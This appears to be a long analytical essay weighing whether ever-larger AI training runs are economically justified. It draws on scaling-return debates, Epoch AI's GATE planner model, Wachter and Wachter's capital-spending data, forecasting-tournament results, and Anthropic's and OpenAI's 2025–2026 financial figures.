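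Ord concluded that future gains would have to come mostly from longer thinking, which gives a model more time but doesn't make it more intelligent. By February 2026 his position was somewhat milder. He expected companies to keep scaling pre-training, RL and inference together, perhaps in a ratio of 3 to 1 to 2, and he saw room for about two more tenfold increases in RL. Tremlett and Ord record his forecast that compute would become about half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

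In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepted that RL's gains come largely from longer answers, but questioned Ord's estimate of how much RL compute is needed to match a given increase in inference compute. Ord had read his slopes from a few data points on charts without numbers. Better RL algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, at much smaller scale than o1, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If the slope doubled in OpenAI's models, a tenfold increase in RL compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, which would greatly weaken the sceptical conclusion about RL.

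Epoch AI also objected that the added cost of longer thinking is temporary. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling by very roughly five to ten times a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones and chips improve. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. At that pace, a threefold increase in inference costs would be offset in well under a year. Epoch AI conceded that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models, which tend to be more brittle in real work. The savings also apply only to abilities that models already have, whereas Ord is worried about the cost of the next gain.

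Other studies also count against a fixed exchange rate between training and inference compute. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of the evidence, warns that there is no general conversion factor, because comparisons depend on the task, the models available and how researchers count FLOP. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what models can do without written reasoning, which is a fairly direct test of Ord's claim that intelligence per token has stopped growing much. In 2020 GPT-3 could handle problems equivalent to about one token of reasoning. In 2026 GPT-5.5 handled problems equivalent to about 1,500 tokens, which take people around three minutes, though the estimate of human time ranges from under a minute to an hour. Epoch AI had already noticed this trend and thought that RL was not driving it and that it might depend on larger models. If so, pre-training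 still provides gains that longer thinking can't easily replace.

### What GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 bought

The most instructive recent test of a tenfold step in pre-training was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, described it as "aiming for another 10x jump", according to notes in *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI charged ten to fifteen times as much per token for it as for GPT-4o, the model most customers were using. Many people found it underwhelming. Ord saw a smaller improvement than in earlier jumps, and he took OpenAI's quiet launch and quick withdrawal of the model as signs that the company agreed.

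GPT-4.5 did better in a more careful comparison. In 2024 Meta released eight versions of its Llama 3 model within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Algorithms had little time to improve between releases, so the differences in the models' scores come mostly from differences in compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimated from these models how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, and used the trend to predict the scores of a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or slightly above that trend. This shows only that a tenfold increase in compute still gives the usual gain on benchmarks. The disappointed users may have been right that this gain was no longer worth ten times the price.

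OpenAI's next decision is stronger evidence for the sceptics. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New RL methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposed that GPT-4.5 had cost $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for the later stage. With the new methods, the same $2 million could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training up to the same level. OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have needed more experiments, data and time, and competitors were pressing. It therefore spent its money where each dollar improved performance most, which for a while was not on larger runs.

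Other developers made the same choice. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, saw this as a pause. "Pre-training isn't dead," he wrote in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and he expected it to become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, because RL compute was growing tenfold every few months and couldn't remain a small share of the total for long.

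That forecast seems to have held. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company has given no FLOP figure. It reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement it credits years of research and heavy investment in pre-training, RL and alignment together. Astra improved a great deal with the larger run, though only OpenAI could work out how much of that improvement came from the extra compute.

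When researchers have varied only the size of the model, larger models have sometimes been faster and more consistent without achieving better top scores. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four models from the Qwen3.5 family, from 27 billion to 397 billion parameters, the same shape-packing task and the same allowance of 50 million tokens. Their best scores were similar, but the largest model got there much sooner. Its results also varied less, with a spread between trials of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the smallest. This is a single task with five trials per model, but such reliability matters a lot to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

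### Faster progress since 2024

Defenders of scaling can answer that measured ability has been improving faster, which is hard to reconcile with shrinking returns. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI calculated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, but warned that figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

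*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a later Epoch AI report, tested whether the change was real by fitting several curves to each measure and checking how well they predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows only five code submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training hasn't targeted, but it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and RL works best, so progress elsewhere may well have been slower.

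None of this isolates the effect of training compute, and simple arithmetic suggests that compute wasn't the main cause. Before April 2024, the index rose by about 8 points a year while training compute grew fourfold a year. If compute caused the whole rise, each tenfold increase added about 13 points. If better algorithms also contributed, each tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts both, added about 7. For comparison, GPT-5 scores about 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of mid-2024.

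The same calculation gives an implausible result for the following period. At 15 points a year, the index gained about 21 points between April 2024 and September 2025. The best models of that period mostly stayed within three times GPT-4's compute, so training compute alone would have to be worth more than 40 points per tenfold increase, over three times the highest earlier figure. The extra speed far more likely came from the reasoning methods, which arrived along with heavier RL, better data and longer thinking. Epoch AI noted that these changes came within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. AI tools may also be speeding up the research. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but cautioned that outsiders have to rely on its judgement more than they should, according to Globaia, a website that tracks such measurements.

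The acceleration is a good reply to the claim that AI progress has stalled. It is a weaker reply to Ord, who asked what the next tenfold increase in spending would buy. It even partly supports him, because progress was fastest when developers were putting off larger runs.

### From the next gain to the chance of success

The sceptics' main point is that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost but adds only a fixed gain. The threshold model already includes this, and three runs were still justified in the worked example. Poor returns on benchmarks are therefore a new reason to stop only if they show that the next tenfold increase will bring a smaller gain than the last, or that current methods will never reach the threshold at any scale.

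The points gained from a tenfold increase in compute matter only relative to the points still needed to reach transformative AI, and nobody knows what score on the Capabilities Index that would take. If the required score were equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 points, an increase worth 7 to 13 points would have a 7% to 13% chance of reaching it. If the range were 300 points, the chance would be 2% to 4%. Past models help to estimate how many points a tenfold increase adds, but they provide almost no evidence about the width of the range, which matters at least as much.

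The index may also not measure the right thing. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. The two views can be reconciled, since a model can be extremely good at problems with checkable answers and still be unreliable in an ordinary job. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires a measurable effect on economic growth.

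Ord doesn't think poor returns rule out success soon. In an essay on AI timelines, he argues there isn't enough evidence to tell when AI will transform the world. When a reader asked how to put this to policymakers, he suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out such a transformation before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

His exchange rate changes the calculation, though by less than its size suggests. In the most pessimistic case, all new spending goes into RL, RL already dominates the cost, and a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth a third of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The ten steps of uncertainty in the worked example then become thirty, and the three runs' chances of success fall from 10%, 11% and 12.5% to between 3% and 4% each.

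| Cost of the run | Return if a tenfold step counts in full | Return if it counts as a third of a step |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100 | 33 |
| $100 billion | 11 | 3.4 |
| $1 trillion | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The spender with a $10 trillion prize now stops after the $100 billion run instead of the $1 trillion one. A company that can keep only a tenth of the benefit stops after the $10 billion run, which returns 3.3 times its cost. Real developers would do better, because they can divide their money between pre-training and RL. A sceptic who claims that even the $10 billion run is not worth its cost would have to argue that the prize is much smaller, or that the chance of success is well below one in a hundred.

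## The view that much larger runs are already justified

Some people think developers should already be paying for much larger runs because a successful one could earn so much. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and the owners of an AI that could do every job would collect much of that. With trillions of dollars a year at stake, a run can be worth an enormous price even if it will probably fail.

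Cotra based her spending ceiling on government megaprojects, but in an exchange with a reader she described a more direct method. It starts with the surplus a transformative model would create, which follows from the definition of such a model. The next steps are to estimate what share the developer would keep and how large the leading developers will be by then, and to work back to the most a rational firm should invest. The reader thought actual funding might exceed this amount, because some money could come from charity or exploration budgets. Cotra guessed that firms would more likely spend less than the rational amount, because the profits could be unprecedented and firms might be unable to raise enough capital to match them.

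The break-even formula, chance of success times prize, gives a rough version of her calculation. Suppose the next tenfold step in spending has a 5% chance of success, about Davidson's figure, and investors want a return of 15% a year because the venture is risky. At that rate, a permanent income is worth about 6.7 times its yearly amount.

| Share of world labour pay the firm keeps | Yearly income | Prize | Break-even cost at a 5% chance |
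|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 billion | $333 billion | $17 billion |
| 1% | $500 billion | $3.3 trillion | $167 billion |
| 10% | $5 trillion | $33 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, cost about $490 million, so a run ten times as expensive would cost about $4.9 billion. A firm that permanently kept 0.1% of the world's pay could expect to get back more than three times that cost. Even if rivals caught up after one year, a firm with a 1% share would collect $500 billion. A 5% chance of that is worth $25 billion, about five times the cost of the run.

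The return is lower once the firm also pays for the research behind the run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. That is one company in one year, but at the same ratio a $4.9 billion run comes with a total bill of $49 billion. The firm with a permanent 1% share would still get back $3.40 per dollar, but the firm with a one-year lead would get back about 50 cents. The lead may well be short, because a competitor who learns what worked can skip most of the experiments and copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

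### A planner for the whole world

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI investment and economic growth reinforce each other, calculates how much the whole world should spend on AI, without considering any one firm's share. A single imaginary planner makes every decision and tries to maximise the value of all present and future consumption. The planner invests part of each year's output in chips, data centres and research, which add to the world's effective compute, and divides that compute between training models and running them. The largest training run so far determines what share of work tasks AI can do, while the compute for running models determines how many digital workers do them. Their work raises output, and the planner can spend part of the increase on more compute.

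On the model's standard settings, the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compared this with Stargate, a data-centre project for which OpenAI and its partners had promised $500 billion, a fiftieth as much. The $25 trillion also covers research and the chips that run finished models, so it isn't the price of a single run.

The planner spends so much because delay is expensive. If full automation is worth about $50 trillion a year, then $25 trillion is a fair price for getting it about six months sooner. The planner also sees a return before full automation, because every increase in the largest run lets AI do more tasks, whereas in the threshold model a run earns nothing until one succeeds. The world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks. The tasks that only people can do still hold growth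 back, though less than Potlogea and Ho had expected, and growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of all tasks.

The same simulation shows the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Its investment figure is similarly doubtful. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model that the numbers are not its forecasts and are much less reliable than the general patterns.

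### What uncertainty does to the planner's budget

By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate any given share of tasks, which no real investor does. Epoch AI therefore added an optional extension in which the planner considers several possible curves, each linking the size of the largest run to the share of tasks that AI can do. The user sets the number of curves and the probability the planner gives each one.

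All the curves follow the same path at first. Above a certain amount of effective compute, each tenfold step adds the same number of percentage points:

share of tasks = s + (1 − s) × k / n

Here s is the starting share, n is the number of tenfold steps from the starting point to full automation, and k is the number of those steps the planner has taken. For example, with a starting share of 10% and nine steps to go, each step adds 10 percentage points. One curve continues to 100%, and the others level off at lower shares.

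Suppose the planner gives 50% probability to a curve that levels off at 30% of tasks, 25% to one that levels off at 60%, and 25% to one that reaches 100%. In the nine-step example, the planner learns nothing from the first two steps, which bring the share to 30%, because all three curves agree up to that point. The third step brings the share to 40%, so the planner rules out the first curve and raises the other two to 50% each. The sixth step brings it to 70%, which leaves only the curve that reaches full automation. Passing a plateau raises the chance of full automation, whereas in the box-shaped distribution each failure raises the chance that the next step succeeds.

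Potlogea and Ho tried a simpler case with two equally likely curves, one that levels off at 30% and one that reaches 100%. They combined this with another extension, the R&D wedge, which represents the benefits of research that go to other people. With a wedge of 10, the planner treats each research dollar as if it were only as productive as ten cents. The wedge alone barely changed the planner's investment for 2025. Adding the uncertainty between the two curves cut that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

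That is a small cut given a 50% chance that AI never gets past 30% of tasks. One reason is that even the bad outcome is very good. If the curve levels off, the planner still has AI that does nearly a third of the world's work, whereas a spender in the threshold model who runs out of steps has nothing. Growth of 20% a year probably wouldn't last in that world, because the remaining human tasks would limit growth more tightly, but the planner would hardly regret the investment.

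### How the planner differs from a real spender

The planner's uncertainty is also much narrower than anybody's actual uncertainty about compute. All the curves have the same starting point and slope, and only one reaches 100%, so the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation would take if it is possible. Epoch AI gave the curves the same slope for a practical reason: a curve with a different slope would soon stop matching the observed share of tasks, and the planner would rule it out almost at once. But Cotra spread the compute requirement over about 22 orders of magnitude. In the nine-step example, the planner with two curves is never more than three tenfold steps from finding out which one is right. A spender with Cotra's distribution could pay for three steps and still know little about the rest of the range.

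Epoch AI also built full automation into the simulated world. The planner may expect automation to level off before then, but it never does. This doesn't distort the 15% figure for the opening year, because the planner has to choose that amount before learning whether automation will stall. But none of the simulations can show what happens to a world that invests $16 trillion and then gets stuck at 30% automation.

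The R&D wedge lowers the planner's estimate of what research on chips and algorithms achieves, but it doesn't change the payoff from buying chips and running models, so it doesn't show what share of the gains a firm would keep either. Because the wedge had so little effect, Potlogea and Ho doubted that firms' inability to keep the benefits of AI could fully explain why they invest so little. But their test covered only the benefits of research. A firm that trained a transformative model would also lose much of the gain to customers, through lower prices, and to rivals with similar models.

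Potlogea and Ho couldn't fully explain the gap between the model and actual investment. Investors may fear future regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits. Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work, which needs robots, and people tend to doubt that the world is about to change drastically. The two wrote that investors may also know something important that isn't in the model. Critics had said that the model leaves out how slowly businesses adopt new technology, while some AI researchers thought it too cautious, because AI in the model can't rapidly improve its own software. Potlogea and Ho still took the simulations as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI might do.

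### What actual spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, worked in the opposite direction. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, took actual spending as given and calculated how productive AI must be to justify it. They added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres for AI:

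| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The late-1990s boom in telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The shares of GDP are approximate because the firms' totals are worldwide and include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. None of the firms had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure from contracts, leases and revenue plans.

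In 2025 this spending passed 1% of GDP, the ceiling Cotra set for a single training run. Training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about 0.0016% of US GDP, or one six-hundredth of that ceiling. If the planner's $25 trillion is anywhere near right, the world is far from spending too much.

Firms' lower chance of success and smaller share of the benefit may explain much of the gap between their spending and the planner's. In the threshold model, the amount worth spending is roughly proportional to both the chance of success and the size of the benefit. The planner on the standard settings is certain to succeed and keeps the whole benefit. A firm that expects a 10% chance of success and a tenth of the benefit should spend about a hundredth as much, or $250 billion, which is somewhat less than the five firms spent in 2025. This is only a rule of thumb, since the planner earns something at every step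 and the firm in the threshold model does not. But it suggests that firms could be investing about as much as is rational for them while the world invests far too little.

Cotra's worry about capital may also be starting to matter. *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI's list of findings about the industry, includes a June 2026 projection that the same five firms' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A firm in that position has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building. But an August 2026 case study of Anthropic on the same list concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

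### The zero-profit assumption

Wachter and Wachter start from the firms' equipment. They suppose that the $155 billion of 2022 just replaced what wore out that year. If AI equipment lasts about four years, a quarter of it wears out each year, so the firms must have owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they are set to invest about $2,450 billion. Some of that replaces a year's wear on the old equipment, some enlarges the stock, and the rest replaces three years' wear on the larger stock. The sum comes out right if the stock grows 2.7-fold (in billions of dollars):

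155 + 620 × (2.69 − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × 2.69 ≈ 2,450

In the model, the best amount of equipment to own is proportional to the AI sector's productivity. A stock 2.7 times as large therefore implies that the sector's productivity has risen 2.7-fold. That increase alone would add about 5% to US output by 2030.

The last step assumes zero profit on the last dollar, meaning that each firm invests until one more dollar would earn exactly the return that investors require. This is the same stopping rule as a marginal return of 1 in the worked example. Given how much firms are investing, productivity must have risen by more than 2.7 times if they still expect a profit on their last dollar, and by less if they are overinvesting.

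The 2.7 is therefore an estimate of what managers believe, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. They assume that the spending is worthwhile and calculate what must then be true, so their result isn't evidence that it is. They mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that never arrived. They also cite a 1980 theory of research races by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the winner takes everything and every firm invests as though it may win, so total investment exceeds what would be best for the firms together. When Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor, the implied jump ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

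Managers who dislike risk, or who want a quiet life, may instead invest less than they should. Wachter and Wachter also note that their scenarios are more modest than some AI executives' public statements.

### The odds of another jump

In this model, investment up to 2027 responds to a jump that has already happened. Wachter and Wachter also allowed for a further 2.7-fold jump, giving it a 50% chance in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, citing the very wide spread of AI forecasts.

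| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Added US output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The estimate for the years after 2030 is based on share prices. In 2026, prices were high enough relative to dividends to suggest that investors expected dividends to grow about 7% a year. A 2.7-fold jump adds 170% to the AI sector, so a chance of about 4% each year of such a jump would produce that growth on average. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that AI accounts for all the expected growth in dividends.

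In the model, a 50% chance of another jump the following year raises the firms' ideal stock of AI equipment by 78%, from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion, before anybody knows whether the jump will come. If it doesn't, the firms cut their investment from $1.7 trillion to about $740 billion the year after. If it does, they need to invest $5.8 trillion, although in practice construction delays would spread that over several years.

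A modest chance has a much smaller effect. At 5%, the same formula gives an ideal stock only about 7% higher. In the model, firms' spending doesn't affect whether the jump comes, and they can wait to buy more equipment until it does. A training run, however, may cause the jump. Wachter and Wachter's odds therefore can't stand in for the chance per step, and their results don't show whether a developer should pay for a much larger run.

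### The forecasters who expected small runs

Investors haven't always seemed likely to spend this much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, and 89 experts on the threats in question. One question was how much money would go into the computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared their answers with Cotra's, and in a companion piece Hadshar compared them with figures that Epoch AI had used in 2023:

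| Source | Cost of the largest run | Yearly growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million by the end of 2024 | 6% to 11% |
| Experts | $60 million by the end of 2024 | 6% to 20% |
| Epoch AI | $60 million in 2023 | 34% to 91% |
| Cotra | $1 billion in 2025 | about 32% |

The superforecasters' median answers imply that the cost of the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Most of them multiplied recent costs by a modest factor. Costs seemed to have levelled off at around $10 million, technology companies were cutting budgets, and usable text was running short. One team suggested that researchers had recently spent so much only to impress others and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. Participants who gave higher figures started from what large companies could afford, as Cotra had. The experts' initial figures were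 much higher than the superforecasters', but the experts lowered them after discussion.

The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low in 2023, as Hadshar noted. The training run for Grok 4 in 2025 cost $490 million, fourteen times their forecast for the end of 2024 and well above their forecast for 2050. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was much closer, at about twice the cost of Grok 4, although she had become less confident of it in 2022 after technology shares fell. The longer trend was a better guide than either forecast. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the final training run for leading models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

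Forecasts of low spending also lead to late forecasts of transformative AI. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept her distribution of compute requirements, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending was the largest cause. Asked directly, the superforecasters were more sceptical still, giving a median probability of 3.75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070.

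People who think transformative AI is that unlikely have less reason to expect enormous runs, but under the assumptions of the first table in this section, they should still have expected larger ones than they did. For a firm that would keep 1% of the world's labour pay, a run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing transformative AI is worth $3.3 billion, over ten times their figure for 2050. They must have thought that the chance or the firm's share was even lower, or that firms would spend less than the rational amount.

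The forecasters had no general bias against new technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. But on four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

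Their failure shows that cautious people can badly underestimate what firms will spend on a run, but not that the firms were right to spend it. The prospect of trillions a year may have had little to do with the increase. One argument made in the tournament for expecting higher spending was that companies would put more money into larger projects as AI earned more.

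## The view that a run can pay for itself before transformative AI

The threshold model assumes that a run earns nothing if it falls short of transformative AI. But developers sell the models they release, and their revenue from ordinary customers has grown very fast. Some people therefore think the threshold model is wrong to treat a run's success as all-or-nothing. If an AI model's sales cover its cost, the developer can justify the run with little regard to how close transformative AI is.

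Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the general argument in a 2025 essay, *Three Observations*. He agreed with the sceptics that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Unlike them, he argued that the social and economic value of intelligence grows super-exponentially, so that each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the value by more than the last one did. He therefore saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially in the near future.

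Altman's claim is that each tenfold step in resources multiplies value by more than the last, say by 3, then 6, then 12. At some point the multiple passes ten, and value starts to grow faster than cost. Ordinary exponential growth wouldn't be enough for this argument. If every step tripled the value, value would grow exponentially with intelligence but still fall further and further behind cost. Altman didn't say at which step the multiple passes ten, and he was writing about value to society, of which a developer collects only part.

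Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has made a more concrete argument. In a 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he suggested thinking of each model as a separate company. His deliberately simple figures had each model cost ten times as much as the last and bring in twice its cost the year after:

| Year | Income from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
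|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model makes a profit, but the company loses more each year because it is always paying for a model that costs ten times as much as the one it is selling. If it stopped scaling up, it would become profitable. Amodei accepted that progress might stall, and expected that the company would then take a one-time loss on its latest run and continue at its old size.

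### Adding earnings to the payoff

The expected payoff of a run now has two parts:

payoff = E + p × V

V is the prize, p is the chance per step, and E is what the model earns from ordinary customers after the cost of serving them. E includes only income that the developer would not have had without the new model. (Strictly, the developer collects E only if the run fails to produce transformative AI, but with p around 10% this makes little difference.) The run is worth its cost, C, if

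p × V > C − E

When a run's earnings cover its cost, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any chance of transformative AI, however small, comes at no net cost. There is then no stopping point, and no need to know how the probability is spread over the possible compute requirements.

If ordinary sales cover a fraction f of a run's cost, the largest run worth buying costs p × V / (1 − f), where p is the chance of winning the prize and V is its value. Covering half the cost doubles that limit, and covering 90% raises it tenfold, as much as a prize ten times larger would. In the worked example with a $10 trillion prize, the $10 trillion run had a one-in-seven chance of winning, for an expected return of 14 cents on the dollar. It would break even only if ordinary sales brought in $8.6 trillion, or 86% of its cost.

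The value of E depends on whether it measures the gain to the developer or to society. If rivals are about to make a developer's current model worthless, nearly all the new model's income is a gain to that developer. Much of it may be income that rivals would otherwise have earned, which is no gain to society. On the other hand, customers usually get more out of a model than they pay for it, and that benefit doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

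### One weak generation

If each model costs ten times as much to train as the last, revenue must grow about as fast for the models to keep paying for themselves. If Amodei's $10 billion model brought in $6 billion instead of $20 billion, it would still earn three times as much as the model before it, but it would lose $4 billion, more than the $1.1 billion combined profit of the two earlier models. If revenue then grew tenfold again, the next model would cost $100 billion, earn $60 billion and lose $40 billion, and every later model would also recover only 60% of its cost as long as both kept growing tenfold. To earn twice its cost, the $100 billion model would have to bring in $200 billion, 33 times as much as its predecessor.

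The chance of transformative AI can justify some of these losses. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a firm that would keep 0.1% of the world's labour pay values a 5% chance of transformative AI at about $17 billion. It would accept a $4 billion loss on the $10 billion model but not a $40 billion loss on the next one. If sales covered 60% of the cost, the firm would spend up to about $42 billion on a run, compared with $17 billion if it had no sales.

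A healthy margin gives some protection. If a model earns twice its cost, the next one, at ten times the cost, will still break even if earnings grow only fivefold. If earnings grow fivefold again, the model after that will recover half its cost.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of final training runs grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold step takes about 2.6 years, and earnings need to grow at about the same rate to keep up. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew, is probably the clearest case of a generation that fell short.

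### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Until October 2026, outsiders could test this view only against leaks and estimates. That month Anthropic published its own figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, and in November it added third-quarter results. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), an average of more than tenfold a year. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion.

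OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, and its figures are less certain. Press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, but OpenAI has not filed them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Revenue grew about 3.5-fold in a year, faster than the 2.4-fold growth in the cost of final runs.

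OpenAI lost about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. In Amodei's example, a company loses $4 per dollar of revenue in both 2024 and 2025 even though every model is profitable. One year's loss therefore doesn't show whether the approach works, which depends on whether the models that the money paid for later earn it back.

Anthropic has passed that test so far. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compared the first halves of 2025 and 2026, estimating the figures for free use and research from the totals in the filing:

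| In billions of dollars, except the last row | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Total compute and infrastructure bill | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Cost of serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use (upper estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Research, training and in-house use (lower estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Share of sales remaining once serving, partners and marketing are paid for | 2% | 66% |

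The 66% left over from six months of sales in 2026 comes to about $10.8 billion. Anthropic's whole compute bill for the first nine months of 2025, including the chips that served customers, was about $4.4 billion, going by the increase reported in HeadTopics' *アンソロピック11月19日にIPO 公開価格1株70〜78ドル、最大644億ドル調達へ* (2026), a Japanese article on the share sale. The amount left over is almost two and a half times that bill. The comparison leaves out researchers' salaries, and Anthropic trained some of the models it sold in 2026 after those nine months. Even so, the gap is large enough to support Amodei's claim that a generation of models can repay its own development costs.

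As in his example, Anthropic spent the surplus on what came next. It made a profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 but had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that it lost $567 million in the third quarter after buying about $5 billion of short-term compute.

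The quarterly figures are less flattering at the margin. The last column divides the increase in revenue over the previous quarter by the increase in compute spending:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Extra revenue per extra compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.39 | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $3.20 |
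| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $1.20 |

Each extra dollar spent on compute in the third quarter came with $1.20 of extra revenue, out of which the company also had to pay partners, marketing and staff. This is only one quarter, and the return may be low partly because short-term compute costs more per unit and research done in the summer brings in money only later. Still, the return on the latest spending was well below the average of $1.72.

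### Whether the size of a run earns the money

None of this evidence isolates the return on a larger training run. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the two half-years, but the company did many things at once in that time, and much of the growth came from businesses using its model, Claude, to write software. One could object that revenue follows total research and the capacity to serve customers much more than the size of any single run. Altman's formula fits this reading, since it counts data and the compute that runs the model as resources, along with training compute.

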